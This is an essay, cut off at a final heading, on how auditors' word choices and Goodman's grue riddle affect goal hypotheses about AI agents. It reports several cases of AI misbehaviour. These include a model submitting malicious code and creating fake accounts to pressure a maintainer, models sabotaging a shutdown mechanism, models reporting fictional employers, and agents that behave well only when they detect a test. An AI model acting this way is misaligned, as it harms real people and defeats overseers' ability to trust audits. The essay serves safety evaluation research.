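# Observer-chosen vocabularies and the risk of confirming imposed goal stories

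## How can a goal hypothesis depend on the words used to describe behaviour?

AI safety auditors often need to know what a system is trying to bring about. They describe its behaviour and look for an outcome that would explain it. Each descriptive phrase, such as "moves towards the coin" or "resists shutdown", is a predicate, meaning that it is true or false of a given situation or act. An auditor's vocabulary is the set of predicates they use, and a goal hypothesis is a claim, stated in some vocabulary, that an agent's behaviour aims at some outcome. Such a hypothesis can fit all of the auditor's notes and still fail when conditions change, if the auditor's words group situations differently from how the agent responds to them.

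Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a corridor and always walks to the right end, where there is always a coin. One auditor writes that the agent seeks the coin, and another writes that it goes right. Both descriptions fit every episode so far, and more episodes like these would fit both too. The auditors would expect different behaviour only if the coin were somewhere else in the corridor.

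Both of them know the agent's policy, the rule (possibly probabilistic) that maps situations to actions, for every situation that has come up. In each one, the agent steps right. They disagree about which utility function to pair with that policy. A utility function ranks outcomes by number, and an auditor who ascribes one to an agent models the agent as trying to reach outcomes with higher numbers. Her function gives the high number to reaching the coin, and his gives it to being far to the right.

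In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used rewards to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. They then put the coin in random places, a change between training and use that machine-learning researchers call a distribution shift. The agent mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end. This behaviour fitted both "goes right" and "goes to the wall", because the coin had also always lain next to a wall during training. To separate the two, the experimenters made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates how promising a situation is, gave its highest values to positions just short of the wall. The experimenters could test only the rival descriptions that someone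 had thought of.

A careless predicate such as "got the coin" could have hidden the finding, because it is also true of an agent that runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment on the same game, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, which might suggest a moderate interest in coins. But a baseline that chose randomly between moving and jumping right got it in 55.50%.

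### From behaviour to a tested hypothesis

In a behavioural audit, the auditor records behaviour, codes the record with predicates, forms a goal hypothesis that accounts for the coded record, and tests the hypothesis on further behaviour coded the same way. In the corridor, the auditor saves the episodes, marks each one "reached the coin", concludes that the agent seeks coins, and runs more episodes.

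Audits of language-model agents follow the same pattern. A language-model agent is a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can act over many steps. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* automates much of this work. A researcher writes a short "seed" describing a scenario. An auditor model turns the seed into a simulated conversation with the target model, of up to 30 turns by default, and a judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as "unprompted sycophancy". Users can drop some of the 38 built-in dimensions or write their own. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

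The dimensions are the predicates used to describe behaviour, so the choice of words enters most obviously at the coding step. Anthropic concedes that turning behaviour into such metrics is "inherently reductive" and expects users to refine them. Coding choices can change the results substantially. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored one fixed set of model outputs for misalignment, varying the judge model and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. The measured rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

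Words matter even earlier, when researchers decide what to look for. A researcher who writes a seed about blackmail has already chosen blackmail as a category. Even the notion of behaviour may assume a goal. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) defines agent behaviour as a set of "context-sensitive, goal-directed actions", so anyone who records behaviour in this sense has assumed before coding starts that the actions are directed at goals. Zoologists have a partial remedy. *Developing objective tools to study rock hyrax (Procavia capensis) behaviour* first describes the position of an animal's trunk, legs and head, and introduces words like "chase" and "play" at a separate level. A later reader who distrusts "play" can go back to the postures and sort them again, which is impossible with a corridor log that stores only "reached the coin: yes".

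The vocabulary also limits which hypotheses an auditor can form. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat goals as expressions in a language and ask what a given language can express. They describe a result that every finite decision problem has at least one way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward function can reproduce if it depends only on the most recent state of the world. An auditor who searches only among such functions will still find one that fits best, but that function will be wrong if none of them can express the agent's goal.

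Testing a goal hypothesis does not remove its dependence on the words used to describe behaviour, because the test compares a predicted code with an observed code. The hypothesis that an agent seeks the coin predicts that the next entry will read "reached the coin", and the observed entry matches. An agent that stood still would have failed this test, but the test cannot detect a difference that the coding leaves out.

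The best practical defence of goal words is that they help predict behaviour. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents trade honesty against confidentiality and getting the task done, defends human-like vocabulary on these grounds. An observer who infers a goal from the first half of an agent's run can forecast the second half far better than one who does not. This is a good reason to use goal words, but a much weaker reason to prefer one over another, since the second half of a run usually takes place in the same conditions as the first. In the corridor, both auditors would forecast the second half perfectly.

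### How this differs from bias and from scarce data

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and weigh evidence selectively in favour of a hypothesis one already holds. In the classic 1960 demonstration, described in *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)*, Peter Wason gave 29 students the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind it by proposing further triples. The rule was any increasing sequence. Most students settled on something like "even numbers going up by two" and proposed only triples that obeyed it, and 23 of the 29 got the rule wrong at their first attempt. Testing 1, 2, 3 would have shown them that the numbers need not be even or go up by two.

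The auditor in the corridor may not have this fault. Suppose she carefully searches the log for an episode in which the agent turned away from the coin and finds none. She has read every entry correctly and weighed it fairly, but this does not make her hypothesis any safer. The two problems can also reinforce each other. Someone whose notes treat "the coin" and "the right-hand end" as the same place is unlikely to think of testing them separately, so her search for disconfirming cases will be narrow even if she has not favoured any hypothesis.

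A larger sample would not necessarily solve the problem either. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* retells an old machine-learning fable in which a network is trained to spot tanks in a forest from photographs. All the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy ones, so the network learned to tell sun from cloud. More photographs taken in the same way would not have helped. Arbital points out that letting the network query new pictures might not have helped either, because a network that classifies by brightness will query pictures of intermediate brightness, and the answers will only sharpen the boundary of the wrong concept. Modern systems have the same weakness on a larger scale. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models which do equally well on fresh data from the training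 distribution often behave very differently in real use.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, gives an exact version of this point for goals. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write K(E, π) for the set of reward functions consistent with seeing an agent follow policy π, which they assume to be optimal, in environment E. This set usually has many members. Some differ only trivially, as when one function is another with every number doubled, and no experiment can separate these or needs to. Others would lead to different behaviour in other environments. Watching the agent in E again yields the same set, so it rules nothing out. A new environment E′, in which the agent follows some policy π′, yields a different set K(E′, π′), and only reward functions in both sets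 remain candidates. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, show that even unlimited feedback in one environment also leaves the reward ambiguous when the evidence takes other forms, including comparisons and corrections supplied by people.

A different kind of data is therefore needed. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can change the environment freely needs surprisingly few experiments to infer an agent's reward function. But their theorem takes the list of possible states as given. If the list records the agent's position but not the coin's, "seeks the coin" is not among the reward functions being tested, however many environments the experimenter tries. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that the other assumptions behind such results,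 including full observability and perfect generalisation to new environments, are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

### Too coarse, too fine, cross-cutting

A vocabulary fits an agent to the extent that the agent treats the situations it groups together alike, in both old and new conditions. Bisimulation, which *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) reviews, is a related but stricter idea from reinforcement learning. Two states are bisimilar when every action gives the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group of states, so merging them loses nothing. An auditor has a harder job because she must find out which differences between situations matter to the agent before she knows what it values.

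Predicates are too coarse when they merge cases that the agent distinguishes. If an agent walks to gold coins and ignores silver ones, a log that records only "coin" will show it reaching the coin about half the time, and the auditor may infer a weak desire for coins when the agent has a firm policy for each kind. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes a real case. In teams of three agents planning a trip, one agent had instructions naming the wrong destination. When all agents could read each other's outputs, a judge model's hallucination score rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which suggested that the error had spread. But the judge counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, including a planner's remark that the booking record named the wrong city. Once Rodrigues separated asserting a wrong value from reporting a teammate's,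 the effect on assertions was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Three capable judges reproduced the original effect when scored the old way, so better judges would not have prevented the mistake. Some other agents and judges did show a little real adoption of the error. An earlier preprint had made the same claim from runs that saved only the judge's summaries. Nobody can re-code those runs, and Rodrigues withdrew the claim.

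Predicates are too fine when they split cases that the agent treats alike. An auditor who keeps separate tallies for corridors with red and blue carpets, when the agent ignores carpets, has half the evidence for each hypothesis and a fair chance of mistaking noise for a preference for red. It can be hard to know how finely to divide cases. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Anthropic met a version of this problem with Petri, when some models reported their fictional employers for wrongdoing. Models sometimes also reported companies for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy, though less readily. The distinction between "harmful" and "harmless" therefore affected their behaviour, but less than the natural explanation, that they wanted to prevent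 harm, would require.

A cross-cutting vocabulary groups behaviour by the wrong feature, so it both lumps together situations the agent treats differently and separates situations it treats the same. If the corridor agent in fact goes right, "towards the coin" lumps coins on the left with coins on the right, which the agent treats differently. It also separates a right-hand end with a coin from one without, which the agent treats the same. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, whereas an observer who had coded the training runs by shape would have predicted the red line.

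Cross-cutting predicates are probably the hardest to catch. Coarse ones tend to leave a residue, such as an agent that does the expected thing only half the time, and the residue invites a closer look. While two features always occur together, sorting by the wrong one leaves no residue at all. (Philosophers know an extreme form of this from "grue", an invented colour word that agrees with "green" on every case seen so far.)

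### What a wrong story costs

Regulators now ask for these judgements. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among the systemic risks that developers must assess. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies on whether they measured what they set out to measure, whether they covered its full scope, and whether their results would carry over to real use. None supported more than a weak judgement that a dangerous property was present. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, but the researchers could not rule out that models were matching patterns in artificial prompts.

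Some of the errors are false alarms. Gupta and colleagues discuss experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. The experimenters described this as self-preservation, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda re-examined the behaviour and traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. A developer who believed the self-preservation explanation would try to train away a drive to survive, when clearer instructions might have worked better.

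Looking inside the model does not necessarily remove the dependence on the observer's vocabulary. An activation is the list of numbers a neural network computes at one layer while processing an input, and a probe is a small classifier trained to detect a labelled property from activations. The labels come from the researchers' vocabulary. Gupta and colleagues tested two deception probes on honest material, such as open sarcasm and translations of somebody else's lie, and the probes often classified it as deceptive.

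An imposed goal hypothesis can also make a model seem safer than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that, during cybersecurity tests there in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. In replays of the test, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, which suggests that it attacks only targets it believes are unreal. But in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

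## Why does the same evidence support one description and not another?

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why observed instances support some generalisations and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives two of his examples. Finding that a piece of copper conducts electricity is some evidence that all copper does, but finding that a man in the room is a third son is no evidence that every man in the room is one. The two inferences have the same form, so Goodman looked for the difference in their predicates. A predicate is projectible when its observed instances give good reason to expect more of them.

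Goodman called this problem the new riddle of induction. The old riddle, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century, is what could justify any inference from the past to the future. The auditors in the corridor face the new one, because both expect the agent to carry on as before but disagree about what that would be.

### Grue and bleen

Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented word, "grue." An object is grue if someone examines it before some fixed future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

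Suppose that every emerald examined so far was green, and that t has not yet arrived. Each of those emeralds is also grue, because it meets the first half of the definition. A gemmologist could replace "green" with "grue" throughout her notebook and every entry would still be true. So if instances support generalisations, her notes seem to support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But an emerald first examined after t is grue only if it is blue, so the two generalisations imply different colours for every such emerald.

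No emerald has to change colour for this to happen. *Mind and Reality Lecture 16*, which uses apples instead, stresses that a green apple first observed before t remains grue for ever. The choices of t and blue are also arbitrary, so there are infinitely many predicates like grue, and they lead to conflicting predictions.

The fact that the definition of "grue" mentions a time does not make the word illegitimate, because whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts with. Goodman showed this with a second word, "bleen". An object is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would need to mention a time to define "green": an object is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is bleen.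 In their language, a rule against predicates that mention times would exclude "green" and allow "grue".

The corridor example has the same structure, with the coin's position in place of the time. An auditor who thinks in terms of coins will find "goes right" contrived, because it means that the agent reaches the coin when the coin is on the right and walks away from it when the coin is on the left. "Seeks the coin" will seem equally contrived to an auditor who thinks in terms of directions, since it means going right when the coin is on the right and left when it is on the left. Neither description needs an invented word, so a grue-like predicate in an audit may look ordinary.

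### Why the prior has to decide

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and have an exact rule for revising them. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E, the rule says:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The left side is the ratio of the hypotheses' probabilities after the evidence has come in. The first ratio on the right, the likelihood ratio, compares how strongly each hypothesis predicted the evidence. The last ratio compares their prior probabilities, which are their probabilities before the evidence. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both predict with certainty that every emerald examined before t will be green. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the ratio of the hypotheses' probabilities is the same after a million such emeralds as it was before the first.

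The emeralds also support "all emeralds are grue". Sober points out in *No Model, No Inference* that they raise the probability of both hypotheses, unless it was already certain that the emeralds would be green. If all-green starts at 0.2 and all-grue at 0.05, and the evidence had a probability of 0.5, observing it doubles both, to 0.4 and 0.1. Anyone who prefers all-green must therefore have given it the higher prior.

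An obvious way to choose a prior is to treat the possibilities even-handedly, but what counts as even-handed depends on how one lists them. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, shows this with two emeralds, each either green (G) or blue (B). Here, an emerald is grue if it comes first and is green, or comes second and is blue. The table gives three even-handed priors and what each implies if the first emerald is green.

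| Treated as equally likely | GG | GB | BG | BB | Chance that the second is green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sequence of colours | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Each possible number of green emeralds | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Each possible number of grue emeralds | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The last column is the probability of GG divided by the combined probability of GG and GB, the two sequences that begin with green. Each prior gives the first emerald an even chance of being green. Yet seeing a green emerald makes the next one more likely to be green if one counts green emeralds, and less likely if one counts grue ones. Treating every sequence as equally likely avoids this choice but prevents learning. Even after the first 99 of 100 emeralds have turned out green, the chance that the last one is green is still one half.

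The same numbers apply to the corridor. Suppose the agent always walks to one end or the other, and the coin is on the right in the first episode and on the left in the second. "Reaches the coin" then corresponds to green, and "goes right" corresponds to grue. Two auditors see the agent go right and get the coin in the first episode, and both calculate correctly what to expect in the second. One began by treating it as equally likely that the agent would reach the coin zero, one or two times, and now gives a 2/3 chance that it will go left and reach the coin again. The other began by treating it as equally likely that the agent would go right zero, one or two times, and now gives a 1/3 chance that it will go left.

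Perhaps the prior should favour simpler hypotheses instead. That requires a measure of simplicity. The best-known mathematical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. This length depends on the programming language, but a theorem limits the difference. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that no description's complexity differs by more than c bits between them. This is because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other, and the interpreter's length is the same for every description.

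A fixed number of bits, c, hardly matters for very long descriptions, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are both short. The difference between their lengths may well be smaller than c, so a change of language can reverse which one is shorter. The emeralds seen before t cannot correct this, because they are equally probable under both hypotheses. Neth concludes in *Random Emeralds* that principles of simplicity and even-handedness will not solve the riddle unless there are further reasons for thinking some languages better than others.

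### Entrenchment and similarity

Goodman's own answer was that the difference lies in how people have used the words. They have made many predictions using "green" and almost none using "grue", so "green" is much better entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. On his full definition, a hypothesis is projectible if it has some positive instances, no counterexamples and some cases still to examine, and if better entrenched rivals override all the hypotheses that conflict with it.

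This explains which predicates people trust better than it explains why people should trust them. Goodman would have accepted that limit, because he thought Hume had shown that no deeper justification was available. But a word with a long and successful history can still fail. *Grue or The New Riddle of Induction* (Donnan, 2016) describes a case from chemistry. Every sample of xenon tested before 23 March 1962 failed to react. Call a sample "inertactive" if it is tested before that date and does not react, or is tested on or after that date and does react. All the early samples were inertactive as well as inert, but no chemist would have used the invented word to predict the next result. On the evening of 23 March, Neil Bartlett combined xenon with platinum hexafluoride and it reacted, so his sample was inertactive but not inert.

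Xenon would have reacted with platinum hexafluoride the day before too, so the date made no difference. But none of the earlier tests had used that compound, and the description "inert" leaves out which substance the chemists mixed with the xenon. The description "seeks the coin" similarly leaves out the coin's position.

Goal words are very well entrenched. People have long used words like "wants", "avoids" and "hides" to predict one another's behaviour and, with some success, that of animals. Most of this record, though, concerns creatures with bodies, needs and lasting memories. Someone who hides one mistake from an employer will probably hide others, partly because they still fear losing the job. Experience with employees does not show whether a language model that conceals an error in a coding task will also conceal one when giving medical advice. Goal words may still predict behaviour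 well, particularly for a model trained on human writing, but their predictions need to be tested on language models.

Entrenchment also cannot decide between two familiar descriptions, and people have used both "seeks" and "goes right" many times. Goodman called conflicting hypotheses nonprojectible when both fit the evidence and neither overrides the other. That seems right for the corridor, so the auditors still have to find a test that separates their hypotheses.

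W. V. Quine, who had been a student with Goodman, looked to similarity instead. Two green emeralds resemble each other more than a green one and a blue one do, even if the latter pair are both grue, and people expect similar things to behave similarly. Quine thought that humans and other animals are born with a sense of similarity, and that natural selection had helped to tune it to the world. Creatures that grouped things badly made bad predictions and tended to die before they could reproduce. (He connected similarity with natural kinds, groupings that reflect structure in the world and not only the interests of those who classify.)

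This is a plausible account of why human colour words work on emeralds. It gives much less reason to trust human groupings of what an AI agent does, because natural selection did not shape those groupings to predict AI agents. Predicting an agent depends on knowing which situations it treats alike, and these may not be the ones that look alike to people. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, for example, chose objects by colour where a person might have chosen by shape.

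### Would it have happened unobserved?

Frank Jackson proposed in 1975 that the fault lies in how the evidence came about, and that no special class of predicates is needed. Donnan sets out his rule as an argument with an extra premise. Every examined emerald was green; those emeralds would still have been green if nobody had examined them; so every emerald is green. With "grue" in place of "green", the extra premise is false, because the emeralds would still have been green if nobody had examined them, and so not grue.

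Jackson's condition can also be applied to features other than being examined. Someone who has only seen lobsters on a plate should not conclude that all lobsters are red, because those lobsters would not have been red if nobody had cooked them. In the corridor, the shared feature is that the coin was on the right, so the condition requires that the agent would still have gone to the coin if the coin had been somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues tested this by moving the coin, and their CoinRun agent mostly did not go to it. The condition works well for goal predicates, and better than entrenchment or similarity, because it identifies what the auditor needs to find out about this particular agent.

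Jackson's condition needs one repair. An "emerose" is either an emerald that someone has examined or a rose that nobody has examined. Every examined emerose has been green and would have been green unexamined, so the condition is met, but it does not follow that all emeroses are green, because the unexamined ones are roses. Jackson and Robert Pargetter later added that the sampled things must also still have belonged to the same population if nobody had examined them. This blocks the inference, because an unexamined emerald would not have been an emerose. Auditors can face the same problem, because a phrase like "office tasks" can cover simulated inboxes in every test and real inboxes in every later use.

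A grue speaker might accept Jackson's rule but deny his premise, insisting that if nobody had examined this emerald, it would have been blue and therefore still grue. *Counterfactuals and Grue* argues that this is no longer just a choice of vocabulary. She could start with "grue" and "bleen" and still agree with everyone else about every fact. But if she says that unexamined emeralds would have been blue, she believes that examining a stone affects its colour, which conflicts with a large and well-supported body of physics and chemistry.

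She might reply that she accepts all the physics but disagrees about which imaginary situations are most similar to the actual one, and so about what would have happened. But if t was the start of 2020, her position would have led her to infer that the first emerald newly examined after that would be blue, and she would have looked at it and seen that it was green.

In *Random Emeralds*, Neth reaches a similar result using probabilities. Suppose someone samples emeralds at random, and the colours give no information about when each emerald will come up. Then any two sequences with the same number of green emeralds must be equally probable, a property called exchangeability. "All emeralds are grue" requires one particular order, with every green emerald before every blue one. If the first five of ten emeralds must be green and the rest blue, that order is one of 252 equally probable orders,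 so the hypothesis's prior probability cannot be higher than 1/252. With fifty emeralds, the first five green, the limit is about one in two million. "All emeralds are green" has no such limit, because there is only one order in which every emerald is green.

A grue speaker can demand exchangeability for "grue" instead, which would put the limit on all-green. Neth replies that random sampling does not support her demand. Suppose there are two emeralds, with a 0.6 chance that both are blue and a 0.4 chance that both are green. If she learns that a particular one is grue, the chance that it comes second becomes 0.6, because a blue emerald is grue only if it comes second. So even under random sampling, whether an emerald is grue can be evidence about when it will appear, while whether it is green is not. This holds whichever language she calculates in.

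Neth's solution relies on a substantive belief about emeralds, as he acknowledges. Sober likewise thinks that people favour "green" because of what they believe about the world, for instance that emeralds share a physical structure and that this structure fixes their colour. This seems right, and it means the riddle is harder where we have little such background knowledge.

### When being tested changes the behaviour

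Every episode in which an agent behaves well during an audit fits the description "behaves well when tested, otherwise not", just as every green emerald examined before time t is grue. The grue hypothesis's reference to being examined was a good reason to dismiss it, since examining a stone does not affect its colour. That reason does not carry over to an AI agent, because being tested can cause the agent to behave well.

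*Mind and Reality Lecture 16* illustrates the problem with a story about a Beloved Ruler. Her subjects are miserable, but they adore her so much that they become happy for as long as she pays attention to them. Every subject she has ever observed was happy, so she concludes that they all are. "Happy" is as familiar a word as "green", and she has applied it correctly each time. Her inference fails Jackson's condition because the subjects would not have been happy if she had not been observing them.

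A language model could come to behave like her subjects without any elaborate plan. If its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests, it might learn to behave well only in those situations. Models can form views about whether a situation is real, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's replays. Researchers have begun to measure how often models recognise that they are being tested.

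The arguments that favored "green" are therefore much weaker here. Neth's limit of 1/252 assumed random sampling and a property that does not depend on when it is observed. Audited cases are not a random sample, because audits usually come before release and ordinary use comes after it. It is also in doubt whether the agent's conduct is independent of testing. Physics and chemistry rule out such dependence for emeralds, but auditors have no established theory of language models that does the same.

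More audits of the same kind will do little to distinguish an agent that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when tested. Suppose an auditor gives the first possibility a 90% chance, the second a 5% chance, and a 5% chance that the agent always behaves badly. A long run of clean audits rules out the agent that always behaves badly. The chance that the agent always behaves well rises to about 94.7%, but the chance that it behaves well only when tested also rises, to about 5.3%, so the odds between them remain 18 to 1.

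The auditor still has an advantage that the definition of "grue" obscures, because an agent cannot respond to the mere fact that someone is recording it. It can respond only to something it detects, such as an implausible company name or a task that seems too neat. If the auditor records ordinary use that contains no such clues, "behaves well whenever it looks like a test" and "always behaves well" predict different things, and the likelihood ratio is no longer 1.

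## Is there a fact about which goals an agent has?

Suppose the auditors in the corridor keep moving the coin and the agent keeps going right. They will drop "seeks the coin", and "goes right" will have passed a fair test. They may still disagree about whether the agent wants to be on the right, as a person wants to get home, or whether "wants" is just a handy summary of its movements. If an agent has goals regardless of how anyone describes it, a good vocabulary identifies them. Otherwise, auditors can only look for descriptions that predict well, and more than one may do so.

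### Four accounts of natural kinds

Gold is a standard example of a natural kind. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can expect the next to match, because every sample consists of atoms with 79 protons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), the existence of such kinds is supposed to justify scientific inference. If "wants the coin" marked out a kind like gold, an auditor could learn a good deal about the other cases by observing a few.

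W. V. Quine argued in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that people start with an inborn sense of similarity and gradually replace it with standards taken from scientific theory. He calls this a move away from "the immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity", in a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012). For instance, a marsupial mouse looks like an ordinary mouse, but zoologists group it with the kangaroos. On this account, human goal words are a reasonable place to start with AI agents, but a good theory of such agents may eventually sort their behaviour quite differently.

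David Lewis proposed in 1983 that some properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined in terms of these. This ranking does not depend on anyone's language, so it would favour "green" over "grue" even for people who grew up speaking of grue. Lewis also applied it to minds. Many combinations of beliefs and desires fit anything a person does, and he thought interpreters should prefer those with more natural contents. That advice is hard to follow in an audit, because nobody can define "seeks the coin" in terms of mass and charge. It could also mislead, because training can leave an agent with a very odd goal, such as the one suggested by the CoinRun critic that gave its highest values to positions just short of a wall.

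The philosopher Richard Boyd (1991) gave an account that suits less tidy kinds. On his account, a kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, and a member may lack a few of them. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, de Canson applies this account to diseases. One underlying process produces a disease's symptoms, its test results and its response to treatment, so a doctor who sees some of these can expect the others. The causal structure of the world, not convention, determines what belongs in the cluster.

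John Dupré holds that there can be several good ways to classify the same things. A timber merchant calls various trees cedars because of their wood, although botanists put them in different families, and neither is mistaken. Dupré does not accept every classification, however. Barberousse, Longy and colleagues (2020) place him with Boyd among philosophers who emphasise what a kind helps to explain or predict, unlike those who look for essences. An engineer and a regulator might therefore sort an agent's behaviour differently and both be right, provided each way of sorting helps to predict or explain something.

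### Does "wanting" name one mechanism?

Boyd's account gives auditors something to check. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) lists eight features that tend to accompany desire, drawn from the work of the philosopher Timothy Schroeder. A creature that desires something usually acts to get it, is pleased when it seems to have it, believes it is good and notices relevant information. It also tends to desire what it needs to survive. These features go together in people, and Schroeder has argued that the brain's reward system connects them.

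Other mammals have similar reward systems, but even in rats the same act can have different causes. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets repellent by pairing them with illness. Rats with little training then pressed the lever less, but Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing. An observer who had watched only the training would have described both groups as wanting sugar.

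Language models add further mechanisms. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes coding agents that split a large task into steps, test their work and revise plans that fail, which is a strong version of acting to get something. But the goal usually comes from a user's instructions, and the agent won't remember it in the next session unless developers give it a memory. The agent's conduct also reflects its original training text, its later training and any instructions from the developer, and there is no clear ranking among these influences.

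"Wanting" probably refers to different mechanisms in people, rats and language models, though these mechanisms produce similar behaviour in ordinary conditions. An auditor who has watched a coding agent try three fixes for a bug can reasonably predict that it will try a fourth, but she has much less reason to predict that it will return to the bug tomorrow, as a determined programmer would.

A word can fail Boyd's test and still be useful. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) object that many kinds in successful sciences do not fit his definition. "Predator" may be one of them. Sharks, spiders and Venus flytraps catch their prey in different ways, yet ecologists can generalize about how predator and prey numbers rise and fall. Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, welcomed property clusters but resisted treating kinds of people as natural kinds. He later argued that people change in response to how others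 classify them. Language models could change in a similar way, since their training text includes descriptions of language models.

### Goals as inner causes

Realists about goals think a goal is a state inside the agent. On the main version of this view, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, the state represents an outcome and helps cause behaviour that brings the outcome about.

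The best argument for realism is that the inner causes of behaviour can differ even when the behaviour so far has been the same. Take two robots that always go to the right-hand end of a corridor. One has a route planner with a stored destination, and changing the destination sends it somewhere else. The other has wheels that turn only one way. If a barrier blocked the corridor, the first would plan a way round it and the second would push against it. A realist says that only the first robot has the right-hand end as its goal. Someone who examined the insides of both robots could predict the difference without building the barrier.

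Goldstein and Levinstein think it will be easier for realists than for people who rely on behaviour to judge language models, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. But two people could agree about every part of a robot and still disagree about whether it desires anything, because they define desire differently. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), theories that define desire by dispositions to act imply that many artificial systems could have desires, whereas a theory that defines it by pleasure seems to rule out any system without conscious experience. An auditor can avoid this dispute by stating which causal role she has in mind.

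### Goals as patterns in behaviour

One can predict a chess computer's next move from its physics or its design, but it is usually much easier to assume that it wants to win and ask what a good player would do. Daniel Dennett called this last method the intentional stance, and he held that a system has beliefs and desires if the stance works well enough on it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that views of this type allow very simple creatures to have desires. According to *AI Wellbeing*, however, Dennett also required that talk of beliefs and desires explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. A stone does not meet this requirement, because physics already predicts its behaviour and saying that it wants to lie still adds nothing.

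In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of them. The description may contain errors, as long as it is still shorter with the corrections added. Suppose an agent chooses left or right 1,000 times and the observer already knows where the coin was each time. A full list of the choices takes 1,000 bits. If the agent went right all but 10 times, the observer can write "goes right" and then list the exceptions, using about 10 bits for their number and 78 to identify them. If the coin was at a random end each time, "seeks the coin" will have about 500 exceptions. Listing those takes about 1,005 bits, so this description is no shorter than the full list.

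By Dennett's standard, going right is a real pattern in this agent's behaviour and seeking the coin is not. So an observer can be wrong about an agent's goal even if goals are only patterns. But if the coin had been on the right all 1,000 times, both descriptions would have had the same 10 exceptions, and the observer could not have used the standard to choose between them.

Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour. One might use a simple description and tolerate many errors, while the other used a more complicated one and made fewer. Both could win money by betting on what the agent would do next. He thought there need be no deeper fact about which of them had found the agent's real beliefs and desires.

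This possibility is more than theoretical for language models, because a small change to a prompt can greatly change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this sensitivity potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they offer two possible replies. One is that each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one wants to write a poem and another wants to win at chess. The other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain what the model does in every conversation. An auditor who chose between these replies would decide how many agents there are as well as what they want.

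### The case against objective measurement

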